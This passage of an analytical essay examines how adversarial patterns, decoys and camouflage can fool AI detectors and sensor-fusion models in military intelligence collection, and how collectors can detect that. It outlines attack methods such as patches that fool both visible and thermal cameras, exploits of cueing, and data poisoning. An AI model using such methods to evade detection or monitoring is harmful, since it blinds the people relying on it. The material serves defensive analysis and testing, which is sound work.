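Zhang and colleagues built their scenario around camera images, radar images and intercepted signals. They wrote that adversarial attacks were limited to one type of sensor, so a collector using all three would probably defeat them. They also proposed combining several readings from one sensor. For example, a collector could run the same photograph through the detector at several sizes and send it to a person if the results disagree, since an adversarial pattern is unlikely to work at every size.

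This is an inference, because the team tested each sensor separately and did not attack a combined system. Their scenario also assumes that at least one of the three sensors detects the vehicle, so it leaves out a deceiver who beats all three. A crew may be able to defeat one of them, the radio receiver, just by keeping its radio off.

Zhang and colleagues warn that combining sensors by simple voting may fail because a case that is unusual for one sensor's model, such as a fatal road accident, can be unusual for the others too.

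### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

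The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software labeled her a vehicle. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. After that, the label kept changing between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each change made the software treat her as a new object and ignore her earlier positions. It therefore couldn't tell that she was crossing the road, and usually predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or bicycle would.

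The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

Zhang and colleagues infer from the timeline that the car did not fuse its sensors and instead trusted each one as its detections arrived. But the NTSB says that the software did fuse all three sensors, using a ranking that favored some over others and recent detections over older ones. Such a ranking can let one sensor's label replace another's without weighing the two together, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to. The difference matters because, by the NTSB's account, the car failed even though it had a fusion system.

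A vote on the labels probably wouldn't have helped either. The NTSB's timeline attributes every label to the radar or the lidar, and none of them was "pedestrian". The woman became visible on the camera's video only about two seconds before the impact. The sensors had been detecting something in the road for more than five seconds, but the software lost the connection between one detection and the next.

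Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that, in Uber's simulation, the new software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version included other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much this one contributed. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar method for military systems. The software would keep a list of objects it estimates are present and match each new detection to that list, regardless of label.

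Nobody was trying to deceive the car, but a deceiver could exploit the same fault. If tracking software starts again whenever an object's label changes, a pattern only has to make the detector switch between "launcher" and "truck" to leave the collector with no record of where the vehicle came from or where it was going, even though it would remain visible in every frame.

### Models that learn how to combine sensors

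In the launcher example, each sensor's software gives its own answer and a fixed rule combines the answers. Cheng, Choi and colleagues call this decision-level fusion in *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023). Modern camera-and-lidar models mostly use feature-level fusion, in which one network combines partly processed data from both sensors and learns during training how much weight to give each.

Learned fusion is often more accurate, but it can remove the limit on how much damage one sensor can do. In the launcher example, the camera reporting nothing can't multiply the odds by less than 0.105. A learned sum may have no such limit. Suppose a model's raw score is the lidar's contribution plus the camera's contribution, minus 2. If the lidar normally contributes 3 and the camera 1, the score is 2 and the model's output is 0.88. If a pattern pushes the camera's contribution down to −4, the score becomes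 −3 and the output falls below 0.05, even though the lidar's contribution hasn't changed.

Cheng and colleagues attacked six camera-and-lidar models through the camera alone. They chose the camera because a printed patch is cheap, although these models normally get more of their accuracy from the lidar. To find where each model was vulnerable, they solved

minimize over p and M: L_adv + λ·L_mask

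Here p is a set of changed pixels, and M is a mask that controls how strongly the change applies at each point of the image. L_adv is large when the model still detects the objects, L_mask is large when the mask covers a lot of the image, and λ sets the balance between them. The mask therefore shrinks to the places where changes most reduce detection. These were mainly on the objects in some models but included the background in others, so a patch on the road could hide pedestrians standing near it.

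Patches attached to an object cut its detection score, averaged across models, from 0.728 to 0.156. That average appears to include a seventh, camera-only model, which may make fusion look weaker than it was. Patches on the background worked against two of the fusion models, cutting mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353. In one example, a patch on the road had no effect on another model.

By contrast, *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) reports that camera-only attacks had limited effect on cars with several sensors, and that lidar was the critical sensor. The two studies tested different systems, and the one in *What Would Trojans Do?* tracked objects over time, which may have let it recover from a missed detection. Neither result is likely to hold for every design, so a collector has reason to test its own fusion model.

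*What Would Trojans Do?* proposes a monitor that estimates how much the sensors disagree. An earlier version, *Partial-Information, Longitudinal Cyber Attacks on Sensing in Autonomy* (2023), describes a similar check added to an ordinary camera-and-lidar system. *What Would Trojans Do?* also proposes having the software track objects separately for each sensor before combining the tracks, which should restore some of the limit on what one fooled sensor can do.

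A monitor has to allow for ordinary disagreement between sensors. With the error rates in the launcher example, at least one sensor disagrees with the others at about 14 percent of the 9,900 empty sites, so an alarm for every disagreement would send analysts to more than 1,400 of them.

### Patterns that work on two sensors at once

RAND's 2022 statement that attacks were limited to one type of sensor was already too strong when it appeared. *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes an object designed to sit on a car's roof, with colors computed to fool the camera and a shape computed to fool the lidar. The object was at most 1.2 meters long, 1.2 meters wide and 80 centimeters high. Against a model that combined camera and lidar data, it cut average precision on the easiest cars to detect from nearly 96 percent to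 22 percent.

The researchers added the object to recorded scenes by computer and did not build it. They counted a car as detected only if the model's box and the true box shared more than 70 percent of their combined space. Some of the cars counted as hidden may therefore have had a badly placed box, which would still draw an analyst's attention to the right spot.

More recent work concerns systems that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one, which records infrared radiation, or heat. Different inks and materials can look different to a thermal camera, so one printed sheet can affect both cameras. *CDUPatch* (2025) used printed color gradients to determine how colors appear in infrared, then computed a pattern to mislead the detector in both visible light and infrared. *MEC-Patch* (2026) bases its pattern on emissivity, a measure of how strongly a material gives off heat. If two materials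 at the same temperature differ in emissivity, one can look warmer than the other to a thermal camera.

*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack that exploits the assumption that an object appears in the same place in visible and infrared images. The attack's visible pattern blends into the vehicle, while its infrared part shifts where the heat appears to come from. This could work if, for example, software treats two detections as one object only when their boxes share more than half of their combined area. For a truck six meters long, shifting the infrared box two meters along its length leaves four meters of overlap out of a combined eight, which is exactly half and so not enough. The software would then have two unconfirmed detections instead of a confirmed truck.

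These results show that an ordinary camera and a thermal camera are not fully independent. Both view the same surface, often from the same angle, so one sheet can fool both. Fooling radar and radio receivers with the same sheet is much harder, but a deceiver can use a different method for each sensor. For example, a crew could put a pattern on their vehicle's roof, park among metal sheds that clutter the radar image, and keep the radio off.

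Delays between observations also help the deceiver. A car's sensors all record the scene at the same moment, but a radar satellite and a camera satellite may pass hours apart. If the radar detects a launcher at six in the morning and the camera finds nothing at noon, the launcher may have left in between. The collector could therefore attribute a disagreement that a deceiver caused to ordinary movement.

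### When one sensor tells the others where to look

Collectors can't point every sensor at every place. A radar may cover a whole region in coarse detail while a sharp camera photographs only a few sites, so the collector aims the camera where the radar detects something. This is called cueing, and it breaks the condition that every sensor observes the target. If the radar detects 90 percent of launchers and the camera confirms 90 percent of those, the pair finds 81 percent. If the deceiver hides a launcher from the radar, the pair misses it, however good the camera is.

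Abdelfattah and colleagues tested a model that uses an image detector to propose where a car might be, then examines lidar data only from those places. An object they designed to sit on a car's roof cut the model's average precision from 91 to 29 percent. Attacks on the images alone worked very well against both this cued model and a model that fuses image and lidar data. Attacks on the lidar alone did much more damage to the cued model, probably because the fusion model could also use the images when it interpreted the lidar data.

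Cueing can also create false confidence if the software records a site the camera never photographed as one where the camera found nothing. With the earlier error rates, one radar that detects nothing lowers the chance of a launcher from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940. Three sensors that detect nothing lower it to about 1 in 85,000. If the software counts two sensors that never observed the site as having found nothing, a deceiver can produce the 1 in 85,000 figure by fooling only the radar.

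A deceiver could also create false cues by putting radar reflectors at empty sites, which would draw the camera away and use up its time.

Letting either the radar or the radio receiver cue the camera makes hiding harder. In the example, the two together would direct the camera to 99 percent of launchers. If the deceiver blinded the radar, the receiver and camera would still find 81 percent, as long as the crew used its radio. However, the number of empty sites the camera visits would rise from 495 to about 965.

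## Whether a model is easier to fool than a trained analyst

Adding sensors also adds models, so a collector might wonder whether trained people are harder to deceive than the software that does the first sorting. "Easier to fool" can mean four things. One target may make a mistake after a smaller change to the material. The deceiver may be able to prepare the change with fewer resources. The same trick may keep working on one target after it stops working on the other. Or one target's mistakes may go unnoticed for longer.

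An inflatable launcher costs far more than a pattern computed to fool a model. But an analyst who has taken the launcher for real may keep believing that for months, while the pattern may stop working when the collector installs a new model.

The argument that models are easier to fool has four premises:

1. Models misread material that people read correctly.
2. A deceiver can find such material without access to the collector's model.
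3. The effect survives outside the laboratory.
4. Nobody looks at what the model sets aside.

If all four hold, a deceiver can prepare a disguise at home and expect that no person will get the chance to see through it.

### Computed images shown to people

Most researchers who study adversarial patterns assume that people read the altered pictures correctly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption on 38 people. They combined ten image classifiers to compute changes that would make software mistake a cat for a dog, or a spider for a snake. In the main test, color values changed by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is enough for a viewer to notice. Viewers saw each picture for about 70 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black and white, and had to choose between two categories.

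People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. Any added noise might do that, so the researchers also showed pictures with the same change flipped upside down. This kept the amount of noise the same, but the change no longer lined up with the image. Most viewers did better with the flipped version. In another test, with changes of up to 40 levels, neither choice was right. A viewer might see an airplane, altered so that software would classify it as a dog, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the category the researchers had aimed for more often than chance would predict, so the changes pushed them toward a particular answer as well as making the pictures harder to recognize.

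The effect depended on the time limit. When people could look for as long as they liked, the changes were generally too small to alter what they saw. Analysts have much longer than 70 milliseconds per picture. Even one person doing all 1,500 daily checks in the earlier example would have about 19 seconds for each.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. One of their experiments appears to reuse the 2018 data, but three others were new and had nearly 400 participants each. In one of these, people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelet, side by side. The researchers had altered one version so that software would classify it as a cat and the other so that software would classify it as a truck, and they asked which looked more like a cat. They asked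 about something that wasn't in the photograph so that its real content wouldn't decide every answer.

When researchers changed the color values in an image by at most 2 levels, people gave the answer the researchers intended 52 percent of the time. A neural network not used to compute the changes gave that answer 85.3 percent of the time. Chance is 50 percent, so the effect on the network was well over ten times as large as the effect on people.

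Analysts also have an easier task than the omelet question, since they can say what is in the picture. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single pictures, participants made few errors even with changes of up to 16 levels. In tests by Yuan, Mao and colleagues, changes of the same maximum size made leading commercial models describe a different picture about half the time or more. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different pictures and tasks. It may still be the closest available for current models that accept both pictures and text, because nobody seems to have published a test that gave such a model and trained image analysts the same deceptive material.

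Some researchers doubt that people share these errors with machines. Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could often work out which label a machine would give to an image made to fool it. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues found that this agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and images. Much of the agreement that remained looked like guessing from superficial features such as color, and it fell to near chance once they controlled the choice of images and answers. The dispute matters for theories of vision but hardly matters for a collector, because on either side's evidence computed changes fool models much more easily than people, who are very hard to fool this way when they have a few seconds to look.

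Veerabadran and colleagues offer reasons for the gap. People learn to see in a moving, three-dimensional world and use their eyes for many purposes, while most classifiers learn one task from still photographs. The brain also has many connections from later stages of vision back to earlier ones, which common neural networks lack. The researchers also cite evidence that networks become more robust with more training data, so the gap could narrow, but results with commercial models suggest it had not closed by 2026.

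### Finding the weakness and using it outdoors

The rehearsal tests on commercial models support the claim that a deceiver does not need access, at least for pictures, but the evidence for text is mixed.

A deceiver has no access to the enemy's analysts, but its own are a reasonable substitute. It can photograph a disguised launcher from the air and ask them to find it. They can only say whether the disguise works, whereas a surrogate model also provides a gradient that shows how to improve it. Nobody can compute a gradient for a person. Elsayed and colleagues used models as stand-ins for human vision instead, but the resulting images fooled people only when they were shown briefly.

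The claim that the effect survives in the field is the weakest part of the argument, at least for the case people usually imagine, a vehicle seen from the air. RAND's printed patterns and the printable decals on model cars had little effect from realistic heights, and computed noise in a voice recording did not survive a short radio link. Pictures and text copied from the internet avoid most of these losses. A web page reaches the collector exactly as the deceiver wrote it, and a picture file loses only the detail that a website removes by resizing or compressing it.

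### Trained eyes against ordinary camouflage

Ordinary camouflage seems to affect people and machines in more similar ways than computed patterns do. In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) tested both on the same scenes, which showed a person in camouflage clothing in the countryside or in a city. They measured how long people took to find the figure, and how far from it they could direct their gaze and still recognize it. They then ran the pictures through YOLOv4-tiny, a small general-purpose detector, and recorded its confidence score for the presence of a person.

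People and the detector agreed strongly overall, and camouflage that made the figure hard for people to find also lowered the detector's confidence. At close range, however, high-contrast parts of the pattern that broke up the figure's outline had a particularly strong effect on the detector. Computed patterns tend to have the same kind of bold, irregular blotches.

Strong agreement means that human observers and the detector ranked the disguises in a similar order. A detector could do that and still miss twice as many people as the observers did. The detector tested was also small, and a collector's own model, trained on military scenes, might behave differently.

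*Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) describes a system that passes cases the software is unsure about to people. When the software mistook a hidden object for background, people also found the object hard to see. When it reported an object in an empty scene, people easily saw that nothing was there. The paper reports this as an impression from the failed cases and gives no counts. If this pattern holds more widely, a human reviewer is good at rejecting a model's false alarms but would catch fewer of its misses than one might hope, even when looking at the right image.

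Training helps people find camouflaged targets. *Camouflage breakers can find a target in less than a second*, an article on Augusta University's news site Jagwire, reports that six volunteers with no military role in the study learned to break camouflage at that speed. It quotes an Army research manager who hopes to extend the method to real searches. The study tested only six people, and only on camouflaged targets, so it offers little evidence about decoys, which a deceiver wants an analyst to find. Armed forces presumably test their own analysts against decoys, but they publish very little about it.

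People's advantage with photographs doesn't extend to everything in a pipeline. A metal reflector can look like a vehicle to an experienced radar analyst as well as to software. People also didn't do much better than guessing when Quiring and colleagues asked them to spot altered source code.

### Expectation and fatigue

Analysts have weaknesses too, and deceivers have exploited them for much longer. Geist and Blumenthal cite an influential older study which held that the deceiver has the advantage because he knows the truth and can assume that the other side is eagerly looking for signs of it. False evidence also doesn't need to be very good when it fits what the analyst already expects. In 1944 British planners led the Germans to expect the Allied invasion at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy. The Pas-de-Calais was the shortest crossing and an obvious place to land, so the false signs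 agreed with what German officers already had reason to think.

Expectation can also make people reject a machine's correct answer, even when nobody is deceiving them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment.

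Fatigue affects analysts but not models. Strom (2021), a US Marine Corps major, points out in his thesis *Negative, suppression is VOID* that a machine opponent never sleeps or loses focus. He was writing about combat, but the same is true of a detector, which applies the same calculation to the last image of the day as to the first. People who watch for something rare tend to miss more of it as the hours pass. They are also more likely to overlook a second object in a picture after finding one, an effect that radiologists call satisfaction of search. A deceiver could exploit this by parking an obvious decoy near a well-hidden launcher.

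Expectations affect models too. A detector learns from its training pictures which objects usually appear in which surroundings, so it may give a launcher in an unusual setting a lower score. A language model's answers can reflect the expectations of the person asking. In the study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, chatbots cited more Russian state-attributed sources when a question demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view than when it was neutral. An analyst who asks a chatbot to confirm a suspicion may therefore get an answer that presents the suspicion as a finding.

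### When a person checks the model

A collector rarely chooses between a model and an analyst, because an analyst usually works from the model's output. People tend to accept such output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. As a result, they may act on something the machine got wrong, or fail to act because the machine raised no alert.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) measured the first kind in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to look. In most rounds, after they answered, an AI system or a human analyst recommended an answer that was randomly right or wrong, and they could then change theirs.

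They did so 23 percent of the time. People who knew least about AI relied on the system about 20 percent of the time, those with moderate knowledge 25 percent, and those who knew most 16 percent. People who had done badly in practice changed their answers more often than those who had done well. This is partly sensible, because the average participant got 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right, little better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

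In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77 percent | 52 percent |
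| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9 percent | 9.0 percent |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of rounds with wrong AI advice (estimated) | 8.3 percent | 18.2 percent |

The last row is more useful because it covers only rounds where the advice was wrong, and nobody could follow wrong advice in the others. It still understates the effect on people who had the right answer, because it also counts people who were already wrong. If participants were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, wrong advice led cadets to abandon about a tenth of their right answers and civilians about a third.

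Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets' rate was still lower after adjusting for practice scores, but that adjustment can't remove every difference between officers in training and members of the public who answer online surveys.

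The experiment probably makes automation bias look milder than it would be in a pipeline. People don't like to reverse themselves, and participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box from the start.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But that figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Four of the nine versions of each round gave AI advice, so 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 rounds with such advice, and the analysis covers 516. How often people turn down a good correction remains unclear.

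The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing. Relying on a system's test record is reasonable when nobody is trying to fool it, but ordinary tests measure performance on ordinary material. A detector can do well on those tests and still fail on a pattern that someone has prepared for it. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A deceiver with one reliable trick may therefore have the most success against a collector with an excellent model.

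### The pictures nobody opens

The aircraft experiments don't test the second kind of error, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that participants who got no advice couldn't revise their answers. Hiding something from a triage model depends on this error, so the experiments do little to test the claim that nobody looks at what the model sets aside.

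In the earlier launcher example, the disguise cut the detector's success to 30 percent. Analysts opened only the pictures the detector flagged, so even perfect analysts could find no more than 30 of the 100 launchers.

The model's marks may also draw attention away from everything else in the pictures that analysts do open. *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness* cites research in which observers looked mainly at the objects a display emphasized and overlooked other important parts of the scene. An analyst could miss an unmarked launcher in a picture where the model has boxed three other objects.

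Even so, a collector would gain nothing by turning the model off. Without any detector, the analysts in the launcher example could open 1,500 of a million images a day, and if they chose at random they would see a launcher about once a week. Looking at known bases would improve on that, but they would have to do about 200 times better than chance to match the deceived model. An analyst is harder to fool on any single picture, but the fooled model still finds far more launchers in a day's collection than the analysts could on their own.

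Analysts also look at images of the places a collector cares about most, and may examine every new picture of a foreign nuclear site whatever the software reports. A deceiver who wants to hide something there has to fool people too, so a trick that works only on models is of little use.

### Answers to the four questions

When a deceiver controls an image file directly, it takes a much smaller change to fool a model than to fool an analyst. A change that most people would ignore can make a model describe a different picture. It is not known whether ordinary camouflage also fools models more easily. In the Dutch experiments, disguises that worked well on people also tended to work well on the detector, but that doesn't establish which of the two misses more.

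Whether a model is cheaper to fool than an analyst depends on how the material reaches the collector. Altering a picture or writing a web page costs almost nothing, and the deceiver can test it first on models that anyone can use. A computed pattern is a poor investment for a vehicle watched from an aircraft, and the nets and sheds that hide the vehicle from people will usually hide it from a detector too. Deceiving a person with a false story can also be cheap, but the deceiver has to know what that person expects.

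Someone who fools a detector can keep using the same trick until developers retrain it, which Moore complained might happen only twice a year. Ten copies of the same detector give the same answer to the same picture. If a disguise has a 70 percent chance of fooling each of ten analysts, and they judge independently, the chance that it fools them all is less than 3 percent. Real analysts are less independent because they share training and briefings, but one who spots the trick can warn the rest that afternoon. Once developers retrain the detector, the correction reaches every copy at once, and the detector won't forget it as tired analysts might.

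A trick aimed at a model will probably also go unnoticed for longer, but only because people aren't looking. *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, from In-Q-Tel's laboratory, also notes that computed patterns are easy to uncover. One analyst who opened the right picture could therefore end the deception. A belief people already hold is harder to dislodge because they can explain away evidence against it. For example, German commanders kept strong forces at the Pas-de-Calais for weeks after the Allies had landed in Normandy.

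## How a collector can find out that its models are being fooled

The evidence of a successful disguise lies among the pictures that nobody opens, so a collector seldom comes across it by accident.

In the case of the Chinese ship, officials found the chatbot's error because they were about to act on it. One of CNN's sources knew of similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence community, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. If the chatbot had mistaken real weapons parts for furniture, nobody would have planned to board the ship, so there would have been no last-minute check. A collector therefore discovers a larger share of its false alarms than of its misses.

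### Sampling the discarded images

In the launcher example, the disguise left 70 launchers among the 998,970 images that the detector did not flag. Analysts can audit these images by opening some of them at random. The chance that an audit of n images finds at least one launcher is

1 − (1 − 70/998,970)^n

Checking 3,000 images, twice as many as the analysts can check in a day, gives them about a 19 percent chance of finding at least one that fooled the model. They would need to check about 9,900 images for an even chance and about 43,000 for a 95 percent chance.

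Small daily audits are more likely to find a launcher the longer they continue, if the deceiver keeps hiding the launchers in the same way. The analysts had time for 470 extra checks a day. If they used them all on random discarded images, they would have a 3 percent chance of finding a launcher on any one day, 63 percent within a month and 95 percent within three months.

Finding one launcher that the detector missed doesn't prove deception, because this detector misses 10 launchers in 100 when nobody is hiding them. An audit of 3,000 images would find an ordinary miss about 3 percent of the time, so finding one is roughly six times as likely when the disguise is in use. The image itself is better evidence, because a bold printed sheet on the launcher's roof probably means it was disguised, while a launcher half under a cloud is probably an ordinary miss.

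Analysts can do much better by choosing which discarded images to check. Some disguised launchers will have scored just below the detector's threshold, and some will be at bases and depots that the collector already watches. Suppose that 20,000 discarded images scored just below the threshold and contain 35 of the launchers, while 30,000 show the watched sites and contain 40. The table gives the chance of finding at least one launcher in 3,000 checks, before and after the deceiver adapts.

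| Where analysts look | Images | Hidden launchers | Chance of a find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 998,970 | 70 | 19 percent |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 35 | 99.7 percent |
| Places of interest | 30,000 | 40 | 98.5 percent |
| Just below the threshold, after the deceiver lowers the scores | 20,000 | 1 | 15 percent |
| Places of interest, after the deceiver moves the launchers | 30,000 | 2 | 19 percent |

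In a single day, even the 470 spare checks would give a 57 percent chance of detecting the deception if used just below the threshold, and a 47 percent chance if used at places of interest.

The deceiver's countermeasures have drawbacks. Pushing scores far below the threshold takes a stronger disguise, and the deceiver can't see the collector's scores to check whether it worked. Moving launchers away from their bases also takes them away from fuel, repairs and shelter. Poor decoys that score just below the threshold would have to appear in many images to make a find much less likely. Doubling the number of images in that group would lower the chance of a find only from 99.7 to about 93 percent.

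A deceiver can't avoid a random check by changing the scores or the locations, so the collector has reason to keep some random checks even though they find less than targeted checks. The collector also has to store the discarded images, or at least a sample of them, long enough for someone to look at them.

### Comparing unlike models

A second detector can check all the discarded images, which people can't do. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the empty images and, because of the disguise, catches only 7 of the 70 launchers. Analysts would still get about 1,000 images containing 7 launchers, whereas 1,000 random discarded images would contain 0.07 on average. Opening 470 of the flagged images would give them a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one launcher.

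A second detector that performs this badly is therefore still worth running if it catches something. It may catch nothing if it has the same training pictures and design as the first, or if the deceiver tested the deception on several surrogate models. The collector should choose a second detector that differs from the first, even if it is less accurate.

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners, recommends combining several distinct models into a consensus. The rationale is that poisoned data may affect only some of the models, so the majority will still be right. But a collector that keeps only the majority's answer loses the disagreement, which may be the only sign of an attack. The collector would also have to record the outvoted answers and have someone check a sample of them.

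Disagreement is harder to use as a sign of deception in summaries, because two accurate summaries of the same documents also differ. Comparing answers to fixed questions, such as which ships a document mentions, avoids most of this problem.

### Test items and red teams

A collector can also feed the pipeline material whose correct label it already knows. Airport security services test human screeners this way, using software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures. If a collector mixed 50 pictures of known launchers into each day's images, a detector that normally finds 90% of launchers would flag about 45 of them. If it flagged only 15, the collector would know that day that something was wrong with the model, the threshold or the software between them.

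Test pictures only check the detector on launchers that look like the ones they show. If the deceiver has put a new cover on the real launchers, the detector can miss most of them while still flagging 45 of the 50 test pictures. The pictures also won't reveal a backdoor unless they happen to include its trigger. They are more useful for catching general degradation, such as from a supplier's bad update.

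Test launchers can also end up in a report as if they were real. The collector therefore has to mark each one in a record that the models can't read, and remove it before anyone writes a summary.

A collector can test its models against new disguises by having a red team, a group of its own staff who play the deceiver, invent them. The team can disguise vehicles, photograph them from the air and run the pictures through the real pipeline. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon also reproduce published attacks, physically or in simulation. They note that researchers publish most new attacks on AI openly, unlike most cyberattacks. Reproducing the attacks also shows which ones the collector can ignore. The RAND team reproduced many, but some wouldn't work, and the team suspected that their inventors had published cherry-picked examples.

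A red team knows the collector's model better than a foreign deceiver does but has to guess at the deceiver's equipment and ideas. If the team fails to fool the model, that shows only that the team's own tricks don't work.

### Alerts on unusual scores

Software can watch for changes in the number of alerts or the spread of scores, but this is a weak test for the collection as a whole. Hiding the launchers cut the day's alerts from 1,090 to 1,030. If alerts varied only by chance, their number would typically change by about 33 from day to day, and a drop of 60 or more would happen about one day in 30. Weather makes the real variation larger. The change is even harder to see just below the threshold, where the 35 extra launchers are among 20,000 images, a number that would vary by about 140 by chance alone.

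Counting detections separately at each site works better. If the detector has flagged about 20 launchers a day at one base for a year and the number drops to 7, the drop is probably not due to chance. It could mean that the detector is being fooled or that the launchers have left for an exercise, and the collector would want to know in either case.

Analysts then have to decide whether a change is an attack. The NSA guidance distinguishes attacks from data drift, the gradual change in a model's inputs as the world changes. It treats slow changes as more likely to be drift and abrupt ones as more likely to be attempts to compromise the model. This rule is reasonable for a company whose attacker wants quick damage, but a deceiver who wants to hide has reason to make changes slowly. The base that doubled its vehicles by adding five a week would look like drift. Drift can also be abrupt, as in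 the guidance's own example of a data supplier switching from miles to kilometers. A collector would do better to treat the speed of a change as one clue and compare the change with a baseline that doesn't update.

### Records and rejected material

Records of where data came from become valuable once a collector has discovered its first deception, though they can't show that an enemy staged a scene. When an analyst finds a disguised launcher, for example, the collector needs to know which models trained on pictures of it and which reports relied on those models. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed ledger that lets staff add entries but not alter old ones. If the database fails its signature check before a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing everything.

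They also tell organizations not to store suspicious data, which is sensible for a company cleaning a training set but suits intelligence work badly. A collector that deletes suspicious pictures may be deleting the only evidence of the deception. It can instead store the pictures and keep them out of training. A retrained detector could then search them and show how long the launchers had been hidden.

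### Speed of detection and retraining

Zhang and colleagues argue that every system is vulnerable in war and that the side that reacts faster gains the advantage. They estimate that working out a countermeasure takes days to weeks, installing a software update takes hours, and training personnel takes weeks. They don't estimate how long it takes to notice an attack, because that depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, and statistical alerts.

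The launcher example shows why that unknown matters most. The disguise makes the collector miss 60 launcher sightings a day. If the collector takes 90 days to notice and 7 days to repair the detector, it misses 5,820 sightings. Repairing the detector in one day would reduce that total by 360, while noticing after 10 days instead of 90 would reduce it by 4,800. A more robust detector could achieve the same reduction without anyone noticing the disguise, but it would have to find about 80 of every 100 disguised launchers instead of 30.

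Retraining may not end the contest as quickly as Zhang and colleagues suggest, because one picture may not be enough to retrain on, and a deceiver who can compute one pattern can compute another. But the deceiver then has to print the new pattern and fit it to every vehicle. Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone would keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if the collector could spot each version within days. Decoys can also help the collector, because every decoy that an analyst rejects becomes a labeled training example.

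They model this contest on the electronic warfare of the Second World War, when the Allied and Axis powers kept finding ways to defeat each other's radios and radars. They conclude that each side had to recognize quickly when the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it, and field a replacement.

The comparison with radar jamming holds for replacing equipment but less well for recognizing the problem. When British bombers attacked Hamburg in July 1943, they dropped strips of metal foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. The operators could see at once that something was wrong, and within months German night fighters had a radar on a longer wavelength that the foil affected much less. Flooding an analysis pipeline with false targets is similarly noticeable. But when a detector misses hidden launchers, its users see nothing unusual, so a collector has to check for deception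 before there are any signs of it.

### What official guidance requires

US rules now require some checks that could reveal when a model is being fooled. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires agencies to audit their AI periodically and test it for unexpected shifts in performance. Agencies must also list their models in a central registry and, unless secrecy prevents it, tell recipients of data when AI produced or substantially influenced it. Staff need advance approval to attack their own agency's AI.

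Each agency decides how often to test. The rules on testing and audits don't specifically cover material a model discards, so an agency might satisfy them with test pictures and never check the images its model discarded. Most of the directive also doesn't apply to free public AI tools that staff use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

The directive takes its minimum risk practices from a 2024 presidential memorandum, which the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded on 5 June. The new memorandum gave officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI and a set of baseline security practices. Other officials review both before publication, and some of the testing methods may stay classified. The memorandum also calls for a test range, if money is available, where agencies could try out disguises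 on real models.

It orders agencies to adopt the newest commercial models faster and from several suppliers. Frequent model changes make a deceiver's rehearsals outdated, but they also change the collector's normal scores, so analysts need a new baseline after each change before they can recognize an unusual score.

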